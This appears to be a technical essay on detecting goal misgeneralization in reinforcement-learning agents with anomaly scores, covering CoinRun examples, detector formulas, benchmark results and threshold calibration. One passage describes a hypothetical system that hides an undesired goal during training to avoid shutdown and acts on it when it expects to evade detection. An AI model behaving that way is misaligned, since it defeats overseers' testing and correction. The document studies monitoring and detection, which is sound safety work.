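Take h = 10⁻⁴ and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and suppose that the evaluators know the false-alarm rate exactly. To give the score every advantage, suppose also that every visit to D raises an alarm. In N runs there will be about hN extra alarms, while the number of false alarms will vary with a standard deviation of √(N × 0.01 × 0.99). For the excess to equal two standard errors,

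N = 4 × 0.01 × 0.99 / h² ≈ 4 million.

Those 4 million runs would include about 40,000 false alarms, give or take 200, and about 400 visits to D. The excess would be above two standard errors only about half the time, because chance can lower the count as well as raise it. With about 16 million runs, this would rise to about 98%. If the evaluators had to measure the false-alarm rate by running the reference policy, reaching two standard errors would take about 8 million runs of each policy.

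The number of runs needed, N, also rises quickly as decisive states become rarer, because it depends on 1/h². In the earlier example, one CoinRun level in 50,000 has a displaced coin, so h is at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the same calculation gives about 100 million runs. Counting failures with a correct predicate takes a number of runs proportional to 1/p, because there are no false alarms to separate from the failures.

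Evaluators who have both policies can do much better by comparing runs in pairs that share the same random draws. The two runs in a pair are identical unless they reach D, so any divergence shows that they reached it, and 30,000 pairs have a 95% chance of including at least one visit to D. This method requires a second policy that plays identically outside D and differently inside it.

### Levels that distinguish two goals

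The size of h depends partly on how many levels contain a real conflict between the goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines such levels. V(π; ℓ) is the expected return of policy π on level ℓ under the true goal, where return means total reward with later rewards discounted, and Ṽ(π; ℓ) is its expected return under the proxy goal.

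A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximises the proxy value Ṽ on it also maximises the true value V. Training on such a level therefore can't discourage an agent from maximising the proxy. A level is possibly m-distinguishing if some policy that maximises Ṽ on it has a V more than m below the best achievable.

The word "possibly" is needed because other policies that maximise Ṽ may do no harm. Suppose a mouse in a maze has the true goal of reaching some cheese and the proxy goal of reaching the corner. If two equally short routes lead to the corner and the cheese is on one of them, a corner-seeking mouse may or may not get the cheese. With m = 0, every level belongs to one class or the other. With a larger m, some levels belong to neither, because pursuing the proxy there loses some value under the true goal, but never more than m.

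Abdel Sadek and colleagues then define a proxy-distinguishing shift, in which a share u of training levels and a larger share v of deployment levels are distinguishing. They focus mainly on cases where u is close to zero and v is close to one. CoinRun with randomly placed coins is such a test. The coupling limit hardly constrains it, because nearly every run may reach a decisive state. In a rare-failure problem, v is small too. If the two policies act alike on non-distinguishing levels, h can't exceed v. A score that works well when most coins are out of place may therefore be useless when only one in 50,000 is.

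Requiring two policies to act alike on a level is stronger than requiring the level to be non-distinguishing. On a level where the cheese is in the corner, a corner-seeking mouse and a cheese-seeking mouse can take different routes of the same length. A score might separate them by route, but that difference doesn't matter under either goal.

When distinguishing levels are rare, the wrong goal is hard to train away for much the same reason that it is hard to detect. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that does as badly as possible on every distinguishing level and perfectly on the rest loses at most u on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training stops within some tolerance of the best average return, and u is no larger than that tolerance, training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment. In two of their three maze environments, ordinary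 training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents on levels that an adversary selected for high regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return. In most of their experiments, this increased the share of distinguishing levels without anyone having to name the proxy. The strongest version gave good results at every positive share they tested, down to one level in 100,000. Evaluators could use a similar adversary to increase h. But the method assumes a reliable reward for the true goal on distinguishing levels, and evaluators with such a reward can already count failures. An adversary that searched for high anomaly scores would not need this reward, though it might favour levels that were odd in irrelevant ways.

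If no run can reach D, h is zero and no score can separate the policies. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for two goals that produce the same behaviour throughout training but not outside it. Shah and colleagues describe an extreme hypothetical case in which a system pursues an undesired goal but behaves in training just as the intended system would, because it knows its designers may shut it down if it acts badly. Its decisive states are those in which it expects to get away with acting on its own goal. If it can recognise the evaluators' simulator, h may be zero in every test but positive in deployment.

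### What the agent does in a decisive state

When runs do reach D, the gap depends on a_test − a_ref, and therefore on the score the agent's behaviour receives from that point on. The choice of reference matters most in this case.

If the reference is the agent's own behaviour, running past the coin is a typical action and adds almost nothing to the score (0.05 in the earlier illustration). Any larger increase has to come from unfamiliar states. Collecting more of the agent's runs or fitting a better model to them doesn't help, since a better model would assign a higher probability to the agent running on.

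An expert that pursues the coin gives the opposite result. If it jumps with probability 0.95 and runs on with probability 0.01, running on adds 4.6 to the score and jumping adds 0.05. One action can then distinguish the two agents, unless averaging over several hundred ordinary steps hides the difference. But building such an expert requires specifying, through a reward or demonstrations, that the coin is the goal even when it is away from the wall.

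Evaluators without such an expert might look for decisive states using a set of policies that all performed well in training. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping many such models and deferring to humans wherever the models disagree. They warn that requiring unanimity may be too conservative, and that averaging the models makes the result depend heavily on their initial weights. Disagreement would be high in a decisive state whatever the tested agent did there, so using it as an anomaly score wouldn't distinguish a good choice from a bad one. It could still help to estimate h, provided the set contained both coin-seekers and agents that go right.

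### Incoherent behaviour and wrong goals

Many things that make a run look abnormal are signs of incompetence, such as the agent getting stuck, changing direction repeatedly or wandering without getting anywhere. Langosco and colleagues' comparison of goal-directed agents with undirected devices helps explain why such signs may not reveal a wrong goal.

The calculation uses paths on a 20 × 20 grid. The agent mixture contains policies that head for a particular square, with varying amounts of random movement. The device mixture contains policies whose next move depends only on the kind of square in front of them, such as a wall or an empty space. Subtracting the device figure from the agent figure gives an incoherence score, which is higher when a path looks less goal-directed.

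| Type of path | −log p, agent mixture | −log p, device mixture | Incoherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 5.7 | 20.8 | −15.1 |
| Right goal, after the goal moves | 10.5 | 30.5 | −20.0 |
| Wrong goal, after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30.0 | −15.9 |
| Loss of competence | 72 | 69 | 3 |

The incompetent policy stands out because it has memorised one route. When it starts elsewhere, it moves at random for 50 steps, unless it crosses that route and can follow it to the end. The wrong-goal policy follows the same rule as in training, taking the shortest path from a random start to the square where the goal used to be. Its incoherence score is −15.9, slightly lower than the −15.1 it gets in training conditions. The difference is too small to mean much by itself, but a threshold low enough to flag the wrong-goal paths would also flag ordinary ones.

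This comparison distinguishes the two kinds of failure, as Langosco and colleagues designed it to. They could identify the wrong goal because they also knew the policy's reward. Without the reward, a low incoherence score shows only that the policy is pursuing some goal.

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) argues that goal failures and capability failures are often hard to tell apart, and that in real-world settings the wrong goal may often lead to capability failure. Her example is a medical system that has learned to treat rulers in images of tumours as a sign of malignancy, and so fails to predict malignancy on more varied data. If wrong goals usually come with visible mistakes, incoherence scores would be more useful than the grid suggests. But I doubt this example supports much optimism, because a system can look for rulers consistently and with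 high confidence. Hadshar also points out that systems whose wrong goals make them incompetent are unlikely to be deployed. The deployed systems with wrong goals would then tend to be those that an incoherence score misses.

She also objects that the demonstrations available in 2023 sometimes involved crude differences between training and test conditions. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is much broader, with agents from over 100 training pipelines, each evaluated in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. It frames the problem as predicting an agent's behaviour from how it was trained. Evaluators could use good predictions to decide which features to vary, and so where to look for decisive states.

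### Unfamiliar states after the decision

An agent's own runs could still be a useful reference if the wrong choice leads to new states. In CoinRun, for example, reaching the coin ends the episode, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand wall, so successful runs ended there. When the coin is elsewhere and the agent runs past it, the episode continues after the agent reaches the wall. The agent is then in a state it never encountered in training, and it may stay there for many steps.

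This kind of novelty comes from the wrong goal. An agent that pursues the coin ends the episode by taking it, so it never stands at the wall without a coin there. A score may also respond to its run, which ends unusually early in the level. But the wrong-goal agent can spend many more steps in unfamiliar conditions, which gives a_test a chance of being well above a_ref. This advantage depends on the episode continuing when the agent reaches the wall and there is no coin. If every episode ended at the wall, the run past the coin would finish much like a successful training run.

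In other environments, a competent agent with the right goal reaches the same new states as one with the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a gridworld where it collects apples, avoids monsters and can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless. The agent trained on short episodes kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes.

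A world without monsters is unusual compared with the short episodes, but both agents reach it, so a score based on states would flag them both. A score based on actions could even rate the wrong-goal agent as less anomalous, because a good agent collects shields during the first 25 steps.

A third example from Shah and colleagues is more favourable to anomaly scores. Their agent learns continuously while chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. Early on, it chops so badly that there are usually ten trees. As it improves, it cuts down everything and then earns almost nothing for a long time. An agent that chopped sustainably would leave most of the trees standing, so a bare landscape is unusual and results from the wrong goal. The reference would have to come from before the trees disappeared, because the bare landscape would gradually become normal under a reference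 that kept updating.

Late novelty of this kind is good enough for estimating a failure rate, because the score only has to flag a run by the time the run ends. It would be less useful for stopping the agent. It also doesn't help detect failures that end the episode immediately or leave the world looking much the same.

### The displaced coin as a source of alarms

The displaced coin is itself unusual, so a score computed from the whole screen could respond to it before the agent did anything wrong, depending on what the score measures. Langosco and colleagues examined their agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference at any stage. A score based on those estimates would probably not detect a coin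 in the wrong place.

Suppose another score does respond, raising an alarm on every level with a displaced coin, whichever agent is playing. Both a_test and a_ref then equal 1, so the gap is zero even though the score flags every decisive level.

Such alarms can still help someone who reviews the flagged runs, because they pick out the few levels where the agent's goal matters, but they can't show which goal the agent has. In the example with one displaced coin in 50,000 levels, the levels with displaced coins would contribute 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the alarm rate of either agent. The failure rate would be 10⁻⁵ for an agent that missed half of those coins and zero for one that collected them all.

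## Turning a run into an anomaly score

Once evaluators have chosen a reference, they need a formula that turns each run into a number. Most published formulas score single steps, so evaluators also need a rule for combining step scores into one score for the run. Both choices matter for detecting a wrong goal, because an agent that runs past the coin may do only one thing in several hundred steps that a coin-seeking agent wouldn't.

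### Scores for a single step

Let xₜ be whatever the evaluators record about step t, which may be the state alone, the state with the action, or the whole transition to the next state. The step score zₜ is larger the less xₜ resembles the reference. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight ways of computing zₜ, six of which illustrate the main ideas.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a step lies from the average reference step, allowing for how much the features normally vary and how they vary together:

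zₜ = (xₜ − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (xₜ − μ).

Here μ is the mean of the reference steps, Σ is their covariance matrix, and λI is a small correction that keeps the matrix invertible. With one feature and no correction, the score is the square of the number of standard deviations from the mean. The score assumes that the reference steps form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. If an agent sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the mean position is in the middle, and an agent that runs straight into the obstacle looks normal.

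Kernel density estimation drops that assumption. It puts a small bump K of width h on each of the n reference steps and adds up the bumps:

p̂(x) = (1/(n hᵈ)) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h), with zₜ = −log(p̂(xₜ) + ε),

where d is the number of features and ε is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Each side of the obstacle now has its own region of high density. But the method needs enough reference steps to fill the normal region, and this becomes impossible as the number of features grows. The simulated moon lander in the benchmark has a state of eight numbers. Dividing each into ten intervals would give 100 million cells, while the thirty reference runs contain at most 15,000 steps. The width h matters too, since wide bumps cover the gaps where anomalies might be and narrow ones make almost every new step look rare.

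Another approach trains a model of the environment's dynamics and uses its prediction error. In the version known as PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), each of several networks makes several random guesses at the next state, and the score is the smallest error among them:

zₜ = min over all guesses of ‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁‖².

Taking the smallest error allows for situations with more than one normal outcome. The score relies on the model having learned the dynamics well, because a large error can also occur when an ordinary outcome is hard to predict.

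Prediction error can't directly detect that an agent has the wrong goal, because it measures only the dynamics term of a run's log probability. Gravity, for example, works the same way whether the agent jumps for the coin or runs beneath it. The score could detect the wrong goal only if the agent went on to reach states where the model predicted badly.

An autoencoder compresses a step with one network, f, and rebuilds it with another, g. The score is the reconstruction error,

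zₜ = ‖xₜ − g(f(xₜ))‖².

A network trained only on reference steps should reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly, but a flexible network may learn to copy almost anything. In CoinRun, the coin also covers so little of the screen that the total error might hardly change even if the network failed to reconstruct it. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, distinguish low-level anomalies, such as a cut in a carpet, from semantic ones, such as a dog among pictures of cats. They note that a white cat can be closer to a dog, pixel by pixel, than to other cats.

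Ensemble disagreement trains M models on different samples of the reference data and measures how far their predictions spread around their average s̄:

zₜ = (1/M) Σₘ ‖ŝₜ₊₁⁽ᵐ⁾ − s̄ₜ₊₁‖².

The models' predictions should agree where the models had plenty of data and differ elsewhere. But the formula does not include what actually happened next. If a fault produces a strange outcome in a familiar state, the models may all make the same wrong prediction, which keeps the score low.

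The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, takes a single statistic eₜ with reference mean ν and adds up its excess over time:

zₜ = max(0, zₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k).

The slack k stops ordinary variation from accumulating. With k = 0.5, an excess of 1 at every step raises the total to 50 after 100 steps. A single step with an excess of 8 raises it to only 7.5, which falls back to zero over the next 15 ordinary steps. CUSUM therefore suits small, lasting changes but is a poor choice for detecting one isolated decision.

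### Scores from learned representations

Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), which researchers have also tried in CoinRun, trains a network G to map all the reference data close to one point c. *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) gives the training objective as

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖G(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wˡ‖²,

where W stands for the network's weights and Wˡ for those in layer l. The anomaly score of a new input is its distance from c. The trouble is that the network can map every possible input to c. Setting all the weights to zero gives the same output for everything, and if that output is c, the objective reaches its minimum and every anomaly scores zero. Researchers call this hypersphere collapse. Designers can prevent it by restricting the architecture, or by adding a further penalty, as *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode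 Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) proposes. The choice of c is also rather arbitrary. According to *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026), it is simply the average output of the network before training, and the resulting sphere can be far from the right one.

A network can also lose the relevant information without collapsing completely, because the objective doesn't reward it for tracking anything that never varies in the reference. In ordinary CoinRun levels, for example, the distance between the coin and the end wall never varies.

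Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, use a reconstruction score for language-model agents that call tools. Their method, OAT, averages a language model's hidden activations over the text of each step and compresses them to 64 numbers. It then draws a smooth curve through the steps of a run. The direction and speed of that curve drive a small network that learns how the hidden state of a successful run evolves. The score for a step is ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖², where hₜ is the step's actual representation and ĥₜ is the reconstructed one.

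Yeh and colleagues collected 103 successful runs and trained on about 80% of them. They then tested whether the score could find the faulty steps in 88 failed runs, where the faults were hallucinations, wrong tool calls and unhandled tool errors. The AUROC was 0.629, compared with 0.515 for prompting GPT-5 to find the steps and 0.589 for an isolation forest, which measures how few random cuts separate a point from the rest of the data. On a second collection of 184 failed runs by other agents, where the task was to find the earliest decisive error, OAT reached 0.758. Flagging the three highest-scoring steps of each run in the first collection found 71% of the faulty steps on average, but only about a third of the flagged steps were faulty. A conformal threshold set from successful runs flagged fewer steps, and a larger share of them were faulty.

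Both tests used only runs already known to have failed, so they show where the score is highest within a failed run, but not whether failed runs score higher than successful ones. An alarm rate depends on that comparison. The faults are also mistakes in carrying out a task, and an agent that efficiently pursued the wrong goal might not make any.

### Combining the steps

Suppose a run has 500 steps with independent scores, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and one decisive step scores 8. That step raises the run's mean by 8/500 = 0.016. The standard deviation of the mean is 1/√500, or about 0.045, so the increase is only 0.36 standard deviations, and many ordinary runs will have a higher mean. The maximum is a much better choice here. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of 500 ordinary scores is usually about 3, and a score of 8 would practically never occur by chance.

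The maximum is bad at detecting small, long-lasting changes. The table compares it with the mean over the run and with an average over 20 consecutive steps, under the same assumptions. For the averages, the table gives the shift in units of each average's own standard deviation.

| Change in the step scores | Mean of 500 steps | Average over the affected 20 steps | Typical maximum (ordinarily about 3) |
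|---|---|---|---|
| One step scores 8 | 0.36 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 20 consecutive steps rise by 2 | 1.8 | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| All 500 steps rise by 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 3.2 |

Choosing a combining rule therefore means guessing how long an anomaly lasts. If the main worry is one wrong choice at a decisive state, the maximum is the natural rule, but a score of 8 is a generous assumption. In the earlier example of a coin-seeking expert, running past the coin scored only 4.6. If each of the other steps also has an action that the expert takes with probability 0.01, 99% of the expert's ordinary 500-step runs will include at least one such action. Nearly all ordinary runs then also have a maximum of 4.6, so running past the coin doesn't stand out. For only 1% of the expert's runs to include such an action, its probability at each step would have to be about 1 in 50,000.

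The length of a run also affects its score. A sum of positive scores grows with every step, and a maximum is more likely to be high when it is taken over more steps. A CoinRun agent that misses the coin may keep playing until time runs out, so its runs could score higher because they are longer. This would help find missed coins, but it would also flag an agent that was just slow.

Evaluators can calculate several run scores and use whichever is most extreme, provided that they first put them on a common scale. Zohrevand and Glässer (2019), in *Should I Raise the Red Flag?*, describe one such scale. For a model with density f, the bits of meta-rarity of an observation x are

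A(x) = −log₂ P(f(X) ≤ f(x)),

where X is a random draw from the model. An observation among the least probable 1 in 1,024 has a score of 10 bits, whatever the units of the original density. The same conversion works for run scores if evaluators use the share of reference runs that score at least as high. With three scores and a limit of 10 bits on each, at most 3 in 1,024 reference runs would set off an alarm.

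### Why low density is not an objective measure of abnormality

Ruff and colleagues define anomalies as observations whose density under the distribution of normal data is at or below some threshold. For continuous data, this density depends on the choice of coordinates as well as on the data, so the definition is not fully objective.

If an agent's average speed over a 100-metre course is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10 metres per second, the density of speed is the same across that range, and no speed is more anomalous than any other. The same runs take from 10 to 100 seconds, but their times are not evenly spread. Runs at 9 to 10 metres per second all take between 10 and 11.1 seconds, while runs at 1 to 2 metres per second take between 50 and 100 seconds. The density of time is 100 times lower for the slowest run than for the fastest. An evaluator would therefore call slow runs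 anomalous if they recorded time but not if they recorded speed.

The general rule for an invertible change of coordinates f is

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det(∂f/∂x)|.

The determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. Stretching lowers the density and squeezing raises it. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) use this rule in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* to show that the problem would remain even if evaluators knew the true density exactly. Under mild conditions, some change of coordinates makes the density equal to 1 everywhere, so that nothing is an outlier. They also prove that altering a single coordinate can give every point almost any chosen density. With two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

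Le Lan and Dinh argue that a change of coordinates keeps all the information about an event, so it shouldn't change whether the event is an anomaly. They accept that nobody chooses features to trick a detector, but point out that cameras and image processing also transform the data in ways that nobody designed with anomalies in mind. In one of their examples, almost all the pixels in an image are nearly black, a few are white, and even fewer are a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to a person. But the dark shades are spread over a larger range of values, which lowers their density to that of the white pixels, so a density score picks out only the dark grey.

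Density scores may still work in practice, but only with features in which the failures of interest happen to be sparse, and evaluators who don't know what the failure will be can't easily check that. Other scores also depend on how evaluators represent a run. For example, recording a lander's height in centimetres instead of metres makes errors in height count 10,000 times as much in a squared prediction error.

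For a game with separate buttons, the action part of the score uses probabilities, so renaming the buttons doesn't change it. But it does depend on what counts as a separate action. If three buttons all do nothing and the reference policy uses them equally, each has a third of the probability that a single do-nothing button would have, which adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the score.

A ratio of two densities does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. This is another advantage of comparing two policies on the same level, since log p_π(τ) − log p_ref(τ) is the logarithm of such a ratio. Le Lan and Dinh note that density ratios require an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. Here, the tested agent's own behaviour replaces that guess. The ratio measures how much more typical a run is of the tested agent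 than of the reference, but it does not show which of the two has the right goal.

### Tests with faulty sensors and engines

Mittag and colleagues tested their eight scores on LunarLander, a game in which an agent fires three engines to land a spacecraft. They fitted the scores to 30 ordinary runs of one trained policy. They then introduced each of nine faults in 20 runs, from a third of the way through each run until its end. Some faults corrupted the recorded sensor readings after the run, and others changed the engines or the physics during the flight. For each fault, the table gives the score with the highest AUROC and the share of ordinary steps it would flag at a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps.

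| Fault | Best score | AUROC | Ordinary steps flagged at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Readings drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.000 |
| Readings shuffled over time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Readings shift to a new range | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.006 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 0.846 |
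| Stuck engine | Kernel density | 0.919 | 0.509 |
| Scaled movement | PEDM | 0.927 | 0.170 |
| Scaled movement, growing gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 0.487 |
| Scaled movement after one action only | PEDM | 0.636 | 0.876 |

The time-series score summarises a moving window of steps with statistics such as averages and slopes, and it detected three sensor faults almost perfectly. Averaged over all nine faults, PEDM had the highest AUROC at 0.874, followed by the time-series score at 0.839 and kernel density at 0.730. CUSUM, at 0.495, did no better than guessing. At 95% recall, even PEDM flagged an average of 37.8% of ordinary steps. Delayed readings are hard to detect because each one is a normal state that arrives late.

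The same policy flies the lander under all nine faults, which change the lander's equipment, its surroundings or the record of the run. None of them is a wrong goal. This partly explains PEDM's success, because several of the faults alter the dynamics that PEDM models, whereas a wrong goal would leave those dynamics unchanged.

The faults also last much longer than a wrong decision might. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) criticises datasets in which a single anomaly fills more than half of the test data, since real anomalies are usually rare. In LunarLander, the faults fill two thirds of each run, which makes a weak step score more useful than it looks. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.636 would mean that faulty steps score about half a standard deviation higher than ordinary ones. Averaging over 334 independent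 steps would increase the difference to nine standard deviations. Real steps are correlated, so the gain would be smaller, but evaluators could still combine weak evidence from many steps. They could not do this if only one step were decisive.

### Comparing steps at the same time

The AUROCs in the table come from a matched-time comparison. The simpler method compares the scores after a fault begins with those from earlier in the same run. But some scores rise during an ordinary run, perhaps because landing is harder to predict than descending, so under the simpler method they seem to detect the fault when they are only rising with time.

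Mittag and colleagues therefore paired each faulty run with a clean one from the same random seed and compared the scores at the same step. This lowered the AUROC most for Lyapunov divergence, a score based on how quickly nearby trajectories move apart, from 0.901 to 0.539. PEDM's AUROC fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. When they labelled the later part of clean runs as faulty, Lyapunov divergence still separated the two parts with an AUROC of 0.812.

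The same mistake would be easy to make with a proxy goal. If most displaced coins were near the end of a level, a score that rose with time would seem to detect them. But when the two agents finish at different times, matching their steps is harder. A coin-seeking agent may end its episode by taking the coin while the other agent is still running, so there is nothing to compare the other agent's later steps with.

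### Smoothing and simple features

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, extended these tests to six environments and fifteen detectors, with ten separately trained policies in each environment. Their new detector, ACTI, trains one model to predict the next state and another to work backwards from it. It begins with the difference

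iₜ = log q_f(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − log q_r(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ),

where q_f is the forward model and q_r the backward one. The idea was that if a transition is hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should largely cancel out. ACTI then measures how many standard deviations iₜ lies from its usual value at that point in an ordinary run, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

On the four faults that Mittag and colleagues could apply in all six environments, ACTI had an average AUROC of 0.958, against 0.917 for PEDM. A version without the backward model raised alarms slightly faster, with no significant difference in AUROC, so irreversibility doesn't seem to be what makes the detector work. Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version. In tests at medium severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using single steps added 0.040 to the AUROC, and correcting for the time within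 the run added 0.009. Including the action in the models added 0.010 across all severities.

Smoothing helps because these faults persist across steps. If a fault showed up in only one decisive step, a 20-step average would keep only a twentieth of that step's score. I would therefore be wary of choosing a detector for wrong goals based on its rank on this benchmark.

The difference in speed may matter more. ACTI takes a median of 1.7 microseconds to score a transition, and PEDM takes 222. Scoring the 4 million runs in the earlier example of a small gap in alarm rates, at 500 steps each, would take about an hour with ACTI and about five days with PEDM.

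*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) shows that very simple features can work well. The detector takes ten consecutive values of each state variable and calculates their average and the similarity of the latest value to the earlier ones. The similarity is s · exp(−D/σ²), where D is the sum of the squared differences and s and σ are constants. An isolation forest scores these two numbers for each variable, and DEEDEE averages the scores. It trains in about two seconds, while DEXTER, a similar detector with 794 features per variable, takes 20 minutes.

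In 24 tests with noise that was correlated over time, DEEDEE's AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 and was higher than DEXTER's in 16. But in 20 tests with changes to actions, body mass or forces, DEXTER had the higher AUROC in 12 and DEEDEE in 3. For four of the five severe changes to a simulated robot arm, PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99 and DEEDEE between 0.65 and 0.72. Aljaafari and colleagues compared steps before and after the change within the same run, so drift over time may also have affected their AUROCs.

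DEEDEE's simplicity is a disadvantage when the anomaly lies in how variables relate to each other. When an agent runs right beneath a displaced coin, its position, speed and action are all ordinary. Ruff and colleagues call this a contextual anomaly, because it is unusual only given something else, such as where the coin is. To detect it, a score must account for how the reference agent acts when the coin is in that place. DEEDEE can't represent this because it scores each variable separately, using two numbers for each. A better model of the lander's or the game's physics wouldn't supply this information either.

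## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

To turn anomaly scores into alarms, evaluators choose a threshold γ. They can flag any run whose probability density under the reference falls below a fixed value, but Zohrevand and Glässer point out that the same cut-off raises many more alarms for a distribution with long tails than for one with short tails. A cut-off on the p-value, which is the probability that a normal run would score at least as high, limits the alarm rate for any distribution. Conformal calibration sets such a cut-off from a sample of normal runs, without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed.

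### Conformal calibration

Suppose the evaluators want a false-alarm rate of at most α. They collect n clean runs, which are runs that they have checked for failures and haven't used to fit the score. They give each run one score, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use as γ the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A new clean run from the same distribution then has a score above γ with probability at most α. (If scores never tie, it makes no difference whether an alarm means reaching γ or exceeding it.)

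The proof uses only ranks. If the new run comes from the same distribution as the other n, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The score exceeds γ only if its rank is above k. The number of such ranks is n + 1 − k, which is at most α(n + 1), so the probability of exceeding γ is at most α. The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the n + 1 runs is equally likely.

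With 19 runs and α = 5%, k is 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, calibrated their detectors this way, with 19 successful runs for each surgical task. They couldn't have chosen a smaller α, because k would have been 20 and they had only 19 scores. In general, the smallest usable α is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵ requires 99,999 clean runs.

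Even then, α is only an average over all the calibration samples the evaluators might have drawn. When γ is the highest of n scores, the actual false-alarm rate exceeds x with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. For n = 19, about one sample in seven gives a rate above 10%, twice the target. For n = 99,999, about one in seven gives a rate above 2 × 10⁻⁵, again twice the target. To get within about 10% of the target, evaluators need around a hundred calibration scores above the threshold, just as direct simulation needs about a hundred failures. For a target of 10⁻⁵, this takes ten million clean runs, as many as counting failures directly with a predicate.

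Someone also has to decide which runs are clean. A person can watch 19 surgical runs, but watching 99,999 is impractical. If evaluators skip the check and the agent fails once in 100,000 runs, their sample has a 63% chance of including a failure. If that failure has the highest score, its score becomes the threshold, and later failures like it may not set off an alarm. Zohrevand and Glässer call this masking, where one anomaly hides another.

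### Extrapolating beyond the calibration runs

Extreme-value methods aim to reach a small α with fewer runs. Evaluators choose a level u that, say, 1% of clean runs exceed, and fit a curve to the amounts by which those runs exceed it. The usual choice is the generalised Pareto distribution,

P(S > u + y | S > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. As ξ approaches zero, the right-hand side becomes e^(−y/σ). A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a finite score. A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan justifies the formula for a wide class of distributions, but only in the limit as u approaches the highest possible score.

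The threshold depends strongly on ξ. Suppose evaluators have 10,000 clean runs and fit the curve to the top 100, with σ = 1. For α = 10⁻⁵, they need a threshold that only one in a thousand runs scoring above u would exceed. That threshold is 3.7 above u if ξ = −0.2, 6.9 if ξ = 0 and 14.9 if ξ = 0.2. With 100 runs in the fit, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the evaluators may not be able to rule out any of the three values. If they use ξ = 0 and the true value is 0.2, the false-alarm rate will be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, or 13 times the target.

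Extrapolation also assumes that scores above the observed range arise in the same way as scores within it. If one CoinRun level in 50,000 has a displaced coin, a sample of 10,000 runs has an 82% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the fitted tail describes only how scores vary on ordinary levels, and it can't predict that a displaced coin might add 10.8 to the score in a single jump, as in the earlier illustration.

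Fitting a normal distribution to all the scores requires an even stronger assumption. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) compares thresholds from normal distributions with conformal thresholds on robot tasks. The conformal thresholds generally did better, but the normal thresholds matched or beat one conformal version on some tasks where the scores were closer to normal.

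### The threshold determines the alarm rate

A detector calibrated to a known false-alarm rate α is useful for interrupting a robot when it misbehaves, but the calibration creates a problem when estimating how often an agent fails. If the calibration and test runs come from the same agent under the same conditions, the alarm rate q will be close to α whatever the true failure rate p is.

Suppose evaluators calibrate γ at α = 10⁻⁵ on an unfiltered sample of the agent's runs, then estimate q by subset simulation. They should get about 10⁻⁵ whether the agent never fails or fails in one run in ten. A better estimator will only bring the result closer to the α they chose.

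Removing failures from the calibration sample makes little difference when failures are rare. With α at exactly 5%, an agent that never fails has an alarm rate of 5%. An agent that fails once in 100,000 runs, and sets off an alarm every time it does, has an alarm rate of 5.00095%.

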